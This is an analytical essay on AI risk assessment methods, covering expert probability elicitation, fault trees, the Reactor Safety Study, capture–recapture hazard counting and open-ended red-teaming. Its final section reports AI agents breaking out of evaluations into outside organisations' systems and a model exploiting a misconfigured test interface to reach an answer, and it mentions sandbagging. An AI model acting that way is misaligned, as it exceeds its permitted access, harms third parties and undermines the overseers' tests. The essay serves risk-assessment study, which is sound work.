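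A simple model of errors helps explain why dividing a problem into parts can make the final estimate better or worse. Suppose six estimates are multiplied together, and each is wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are random, with some estimates too high and others too low, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. That may be much better than a direct guess that could be wrong by a factor of 100. But if all six errors are in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of about 11. Dividing a problem therefore reduces the effect of random errors but compounds a shared bias, such as a general reluctance to say 95%.

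MacGregor and Armstrong had people estimate quantities with known answers. A 1993 experiment by Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin was closer to risk assessment. People gave probability distributions for uncertain quantities, with and without dividing the problem into parts. The researchers found no improvement from dividing it, either in accuracy or in calibration, which is how closely people's stated confidence matched how often they were right. Bosse's team did get a small gain from subquestions, but its forecasters were not human.

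Because an AI catastrophe is extreme and uncertain, MacGregor and Armstrong's result gives some reason to divide it into steps. But their participants had rough knowledge of the parts, such as how many people live in a country. If experts know no more about whether "the AI system escapes containment" than about the whole catastrophe, dividing the problem only gives them more quantities to guess. It seems most likely to help when there is separate evidence for at least some steps, such as how long a company takes to shut down a model in a drill.

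### What organisers can do about it

One remedy is to ask experts for the probability of the whole event and of its parts, and then have them reconcile the answers. In the fault tree for the grid attack, the parts gave 8.1%. Suppose an expert had earlier said 2% when asked about the whole attack. She can't believe both, so she has to decide whether she had forgotten a path, exaggerated a step or ignored a dependence. Organisers should ask for the whole first, because otherwise she may repeat the calculated total. They should also show her the running product of her probabilities, because someone who accepts each of Carlsmith's first four may still be surprised that together they imply a 14% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 2070.

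Reconciling an expert's figures makes them consistent but not necessarily accurate. The four groups of Tel Aviv doctors gave probabilities that totalled 164%, and dividing each by 1.64 would bring the total to 100%. All four were too high, so this would move each in the right direction, but it assumes that each was too high by the same proportion. The expert with 2% and 8.1% might also slightly lower the probability of every step until the product came to 2%. Organisers should ask her to explain each change, because she could make her numbers consistent this way without understanding the risk any better.

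Asking with two different structures exposes the problem better. Fischhoff and MacGregor asked four groups how deadly various illnesses were, using a different form of the same question for each. Slovic and colleagues convert all the average answers to deaths per 100,000 patients:

| Question | Influenza | Diabetes | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many of every 100,000 patients die? | 393 | 487 | 13,011 |
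| If this many people have it, how many die? | 6 | 101 | 3,666 |
| For each person who dies, how many survive? | 26 | 52 | 131 |
| If this many people die, how many survive? | 511 | 5,666 | 27,477 |
| Actual rate | 1 | 800 | 16,250 |

For heart attacks, the highest average was about 210 times the lowest. No form was consistently the most accurate. The first came closest for diabetes and heart attacks but was far too high for influenza. If the organisers had used only one form, they could not have told from the answers how much the choice of form mattered.

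For an AI risk, half the panel could estimate the probability of a catastrophe by considering the steps that lead to it, and the other half by considering how people might prevent it. The structure would hardly matter if the results were 5% and 8%, but if they were 5% and 60%, the organisers should publish both and try to find out why they differ, since an average would hide the difference, which is the most important finding. Different people should answer each version, because someone who answers both will probably try to make the answers agree. This doubles the number of experts needed, which is a serious difficulty in a small field, but a rough test on one or two important questions would be feasible.

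Conditional questions are the best way to handle dependence between steps, provided they describe the condition properly. An expert can easily read "How likely is step three, given steps one and two?" as "How likely is step three?" It helps to ask her first what else would probably be true if the first two steps had happened. If she answers that companies must have been racing, the organisers can make the race a separate variable and ask about every step with and without it. In the example above, this means seven questions instead of three. The extra questions are worthwhile for a cause that affects several steps, but probably not for every minor influence.

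A tree needs an explicit branch for "other" causes, but including one isn't enough. Every tree in the car experiments had one, and people still gave it far too little probability. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking broad categories and comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. Organisers could follow this advice by having each expert write down several causes that aren't in the tree before giving "other" a probability. Too much prompting might inflate the estimate for "other", just as the original list inflated the estimates for the named branches. Organisers could look for the right amount by removing branches from a tree of past aircraft accidents, where investigators have recorded the causes, and seeing which instructions bring people's estimates for "other" closest to the true share.

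## How to judge whether the search for risks has been complete enough

An "other" branch in a risk model needs a probability, which depends on how much the search for risks has missed. Analysts can't count risks that nobody has thought of, so no method can prove that a list is complete. But they can look for evidence about how much is missing and whether it is likely to matter. Nuclear engineers argued about this at length in the 1970s.

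### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The Reactor Safety Study, which the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in October 1975, attempted to find every accident sequence that mattered in a nuclear power plant and estimate its probability. More than 50 people worked on it for three years, according to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*. Many specialists had thought such a study impossible. General Electric had tried something similar in the 1950s and failed, partly because its staff found it hard to imagine all the ways a reactor could go wrong.

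After a congressman complained that the study misleadingly appeared certain and comprehensive, the NRC asked seven experts led by the physicist Hal Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, wrote that it is "conceptually impossible" for fault trees and event trees to be complete in a mathematical sense. As a weaker test, they proposed that analysts show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to the risk. They counted a contribution as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

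A study could pass this test despite leaving out thousands of sequences, or fail because it left out one. Analysts can check whether the sequences they discarded matter in total by adding up rough estimates for them, but the sum cannot include sequences nobody thought of. The study team had discarded many sequences as too improbable to matter, and said that they did not matter in total either. The reviewers had no reason to doubt this but had not verified it.

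For those sequences, the reviewers turned to the operating record, which by then covered several hundred reactor-years. A long record without a core melt limits how high the total risk can plausibly be, including the risk from causes nobody has listed. If the true chance of a core melt were 1% per reactor per year, there would be only about a 5% chance of 300 reactor-years passing without one. Some reviewers also reasoned that warning signs of any major unlisted accident should have begun to appear. They concluded that unlisted sequences might multiply the study's estimate by a small factor, but not by ten or more. Others had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by the operating record.

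AI developers can't rely on a record like this, because their models change so often that a year without a disaster is weak evidence about the following year.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, turned off pumps they needed.

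The study had covered some of this. It had shown that small leaks of coolant were more important than people thought, at a time when most safety work dealt with large ones, and the accident at Three Mile Island involved a small leak. It had also predicted that the containment would hold after severe damage to the core. But Bartel notes that its analysis, which was of a different make of reactor, contained no sequence in which operators misread a meter and turned off the pumps.

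Robert Budnitz, one of the Lewis reviewers, said about 40 years later that the study had missed no important accident sequences. That seems fair if "sequence" means a broad class of accident, such as a small leak, and if the claim covers only what the team set out to study, mainly faults inside a plant running at full power. But the study did miss the particular path that the accident at Three Mile Island took. A claim that a list is complete therefore means little without a stated level of detail.

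Earlier, in September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the same make of reactor, and the operators had also cut off emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. A year later, Lewis and colleagues wrote that if precursors of unlisted accidents had occurred, they had "so far escaped recognition", with the possible exception of a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. The Davis-Besse incident was such a precursor, and recognising it might have improved safety more than adding accidents to the list.

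### Two teams, one system

A more direct way to test a search is to give two teams the same system and compare what they find. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports such a test at a London service for patients on the blood thinner warfarin. One group of five used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), a brainstorming method in which a facilitator asks what would happen if each step of the work went wrong. A second group of five, from the same professions, used a form of FMEA adapted for healthcare. Both groups worked on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same description of the service.

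The SWIFT group found 61 risks in two hours and the FMEA group found 72 in six. Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other. The lists also overlapped little with the risks that staff had already identified by investigating incidents, holding interviews and discussing safety at board meetings. Anyone who used only one of these sources would have missed a large share of the risks in the others.

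The experiment can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people, because a different group used each method. In an earlier test, two hospital groups used FMEA on the same process, the use of two antibiotics, and their lists had only a small number of risks in common. This suggests that the people matter a good deal, so a second team may be worth having even if it uses the same method.

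These counts depend on someone's judgement about which risks are the same. For example, one group listed "unaware of patient transport needs", which covers only part of a risk the other group listed, failing to learn about patients' special requirements. When two of the researchers first matched the lists separately, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48. (Kappa is 0 if people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they agree perfectly.) They then added a category for partial matches and settled their remaining disagreements by discussion.

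Checking a search against accident reports doesn't require a second team. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes work by the safety researcher Suokas, who counted how many of the hazards in accident reports each hazard-identification method had also found. HAZOP (hazard and operability study) found 71% of them. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards, so experience alone doesn't guarantee a thorough search. But accident reports contain only hazards that have already caused accidents, so they are least useful for a catastrophe that has never happened.

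### Estimating how many hazards are missing

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, releasing them and catching a second batch. The share of the second batch with tags shows roughly what share of all the fish they caught the first time. Safety engineers can use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, on two lists of hazards:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of hazards each team found, m is the number both found, and N is the estimated total. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and 10 of these are found by both. The second team has then found half of the first team's hazards. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 15 hazards are half of the total, so the total is 30. Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so about five are still missing.

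Caseley and colleagues tried this on two companies competing to supply equipment to the British Ministry of Defence. Both had to meet the same requirements and safety standard, and they recorded almost the same number of hours on related safety work. One auditor compared their lists halfway through the competition, and a second compared them at the end without seeing the first auditor's results.

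| | Company 1 | Company 2 | In common | Found in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| At the end | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

On these figures, the companies together had found 83% of the hazards halfway through and 98% by the end, when each alone had found about 85%. Some omissions were surprisingly simple. One company had listed excessive vibration but not inadequate ventilation, and the other had done the reverse. The ministry later told the winner about some of the hazards it might have missed.

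Part of the improvement may come from the change of auditor, because matching the two companies' hazards required judgment. An auditor had to decide, for instance, whether one company's "human error" covered the other's inadequate training, inadequate manuals and stressful working conditions. If the second auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35, the estimated total would have been about 55 hazards, of which the companies would have found 51.

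Companies that find the same hazard may also judge its severity differently. The two companies gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 hazards they both found. Two others were rated negligible by one company and catastrophic by the other. Some of the differences had good explanations, such as one design's use of more toxic materials.

When the lists are short, a few more or fewer matches can change the estimate a great deal. In the first example, an overlap of five instead of ten would double the estimated total from 30 to 60. Software engineers use the same technique to estimate how many defects their inspections have missed. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* describes extreme over- and underestimates as a known weakness of the technique.

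### When both teams have the same blind spot

The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that no hazard is easier to find than another. Real hazards differ, and this makes the estimate too low. Suppose a system has 40 hazards. Twenty are obvious, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of them. The other 20 are obscure, and each team has only a 10% chance. On average each team finds 20 hazards (18 obvious and two obscure), and about 16.4 are common to both:

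N = 20 × 20 / 16.4 = 24.4

Together the teams have found 23.6 hazards on average, which is 59% of the total, but the large overlap between their findings makes it seem that they have found 97%. They would take the overlap as a sign that few hazards of any kind are left, when it shows that they are good at finding obvious ones.

If neither team can find the obscure hazards, the overlap between their lists doesn't show how many there are. Teams that find 20 and 15 hazards, with 10 in common, will estimate a total of 30 even if the real total is 300.

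The formula will also greatly overestimate the total if one team concentrates on software and the other on staff, since they will have few hazards in common. A small overlap therefore doesn't prove that the search was bad. For a list of possible catastrophes, though, an underestimate is more dangerous, because it gives people a reason to stop looking.

If two AI companies compared their lists of risks, a large overlap would probably reflect mostly shared reading, since both are likely to have started from the same taxonomies and read the same papers. To learn more from the comparison, an organiser would have to keep the teams apart and give them different material and methods. For example, one team might start from the MIT AI Risk Repository, while another, made up of fraud investigators and power engineers who had never seen it, might start from a description of what the system can do.

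It also helps to record which areas nobody has examined. Taylor says in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* that an analyst should know which types of hazard have been found and which have not been investigated. A statement such as "We examined the model and its filters but not the companies that resell access to it" is more useful to a reader than an estimate that the list is 90% complete, because the reader can decide whether the resellers matter.

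### What AI developers are supposed to look for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to assessing four specified risks (CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and looking for other systemic risks that their models could cause. They then write scenarios for each risk they identify and base their risk models on these scenarios. The code calls for an appropriate number of scenarios but doesn't specify the number, so it gives companies and regulators no way to test whether the search has gone far enough.

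The code also names the places to look for risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as a model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave), its affordances, and "other systemic risk sources", which include its configuration and the context in which people use it.

Companies' own frameworks are narrower, and most track the three domains that the Frontier Model Forum found in its survey. Ziosi and colleagues add that many frameworks concentrate on capabilities and on propensities such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), and give less systematic attention to affordances and context. A company could follow such a framework carefully and still miss the danger in the invented release decision, where engineers connected a tested model to a new tool.

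Ziosi's team classify this neglect as a failure to apply what people already agree on, which a company could start to correct immediately. They also point out that existing techniques cope badly with complex interactions and unknown risks. They treat this as a challenge to traditional risk management itself, which better compliance won't solve. They also warn against relying on past incidents to identify future ones, because many incident databases depend on voluntary reports and may contain the most publicized events rather than the most probable or severe.

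Published risk scenarios leave further gaps. Touzet and colleagues find that they tend to deal with a single domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and don't usually cover the whole path from hazard to harm. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of systematic risk identification among the main deficiencies of companies' safety policies. Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray co-authored all three papers, so the papers are not fully independent. They may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence for that reason, as is an overlap between two teams that have read the same books.

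Campos and colleagues propose that a developer start with the risks in the published literature and drop one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, documenting the reason. A company that tracks three domains would have to justify leaving out most of the 24 categories in the MIT taxonomy. Scientists agree on so little about AI risk that almost none of these risks could be dropped, and a small company could spend most of its time on paperwork. A workable version might let a developer set a risk aside for a stated reason, provided it also named the evidence that would put the risk back on the list.

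### Open-ended red-teaming

To find risks that aren't in the literature, Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red-teaming. Red-teamers try to make a system do something harmful. They usually work on a set topic, such as whether a model will help make a weapon, but here they may pursue any kind of danger they come across. The developer's staff and outside groups would take part, with enough expertise, time and access to the model. The developer would promise not to interfere with or suppress the outsiders' findings.

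The aim is to find factors that the developer's risk model left out. Campos and colleagues give the example of an AI system that can read very long texts. Modellers might have assumed that the system could help with a biological weapon only through what it learned in training. That assumption fails if a user can give it a stack of specialist papers, even if the developer removed those papers from the training data. The developer would then have to add this path to the risk model and repeat the assessment.

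Most strange behaviour will turn out to be harmless, so the red-teamers' findings would go through several stages of triage. Someone might sketch a fishbone diagram at an early stage, and only findings that still looked serious would get a full risk model.

Red-teaming has an advantage over methods that rely on documents and imagination, because testers can observe behaviour they didn't expect. But they see only the model, so they are unlikely to discover risks such as AI increasing unemployment, or two companies' systems interacting badly after release.

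Red-teaming doesn't show when to stop searching either. If two groups tested the same model separately, the developer could compare their findings to get at least a rough capture–recapture estimate of how many problems remain unfound. Releasing the model would be hard to defend if each group kept finding serious problems that the other had missed. If both groups found the same problems, the developer would still have to ask whether this was only because they had used similar methods.

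### The agents that left their tests

In 2026 AI developers disclosed that agents had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during evaluations, so the tests themselves had become a source of danger. These incidents provide a small check on how complete earlier searches for risks were, much as Three Mile Island did for the Reactor Safety Study.

Earlier lists included the category. The MIT taxonomy's "dangerous capabilities" covers cyber-offence even when no person intended it. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum listed both advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. One of the forecasting questions that McCaslin's team published in 2024 counted autonomous hacking by an AI system as a form of power-seeking.

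It is harder to find a risk scenario that describes the path, in which a developer sets an agent a test, the barriers around the test fail, and the agent attacks an outsider. Several earlier works came close:

| Work | What it has in common with the incidents | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum, 2017 | Containment fails | The AI is a superintelligence that causes a global catastrophe |
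| Koessler and Schuett, 2023 | Something goes wrong while a company tests a model that can act on its own | The model avoids shutdown |
| Mylius, 2025 | An agent inside a company does something its developer doesn't want | The loss is the company's own secret code |

None of these is the path the agents took. Someone may still have described that path, since companies rarely publish their internal scenarios and a scenario may be in a paper that few people have read. These documents show at most that the lists included the general danger and that some well-known analyses covered similar paths.

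As with Three Mile Island, there had been a precursor. In September 2024, OpenAI's system card for its o1 model described a hacking test in which a target had failed to start. The model scanned the test network, found a badly configured control interface and used it to get the answer another way. It stayed within OpenAI's test systems and did no damage. An analyst looking for hazards in the test itself could have asked what would happen if the next badly configured connection led outside those systems.

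Such a warning is easy to pick out afterwards, and safety reports contain many odd events that turn out to be unimportant. The check also has the same weakness as reviews of old horizon scans, because it considers only a risk that has already materialised. One success in identifying a category of risk is very little evidence of how many other categories are missing.

A correct category of risk would not have been enough to elicit a probability for these incidents. An expert asked how likely criminals were to use an AI model to attack a company would not have counted them. An expert asked about AI systems escaping human control might not have counted them either, if she pictured a system with aims of its own rather than an agent pursuing the task in its test. Both experts could have answered their questions well without estimating the probability of what happened.
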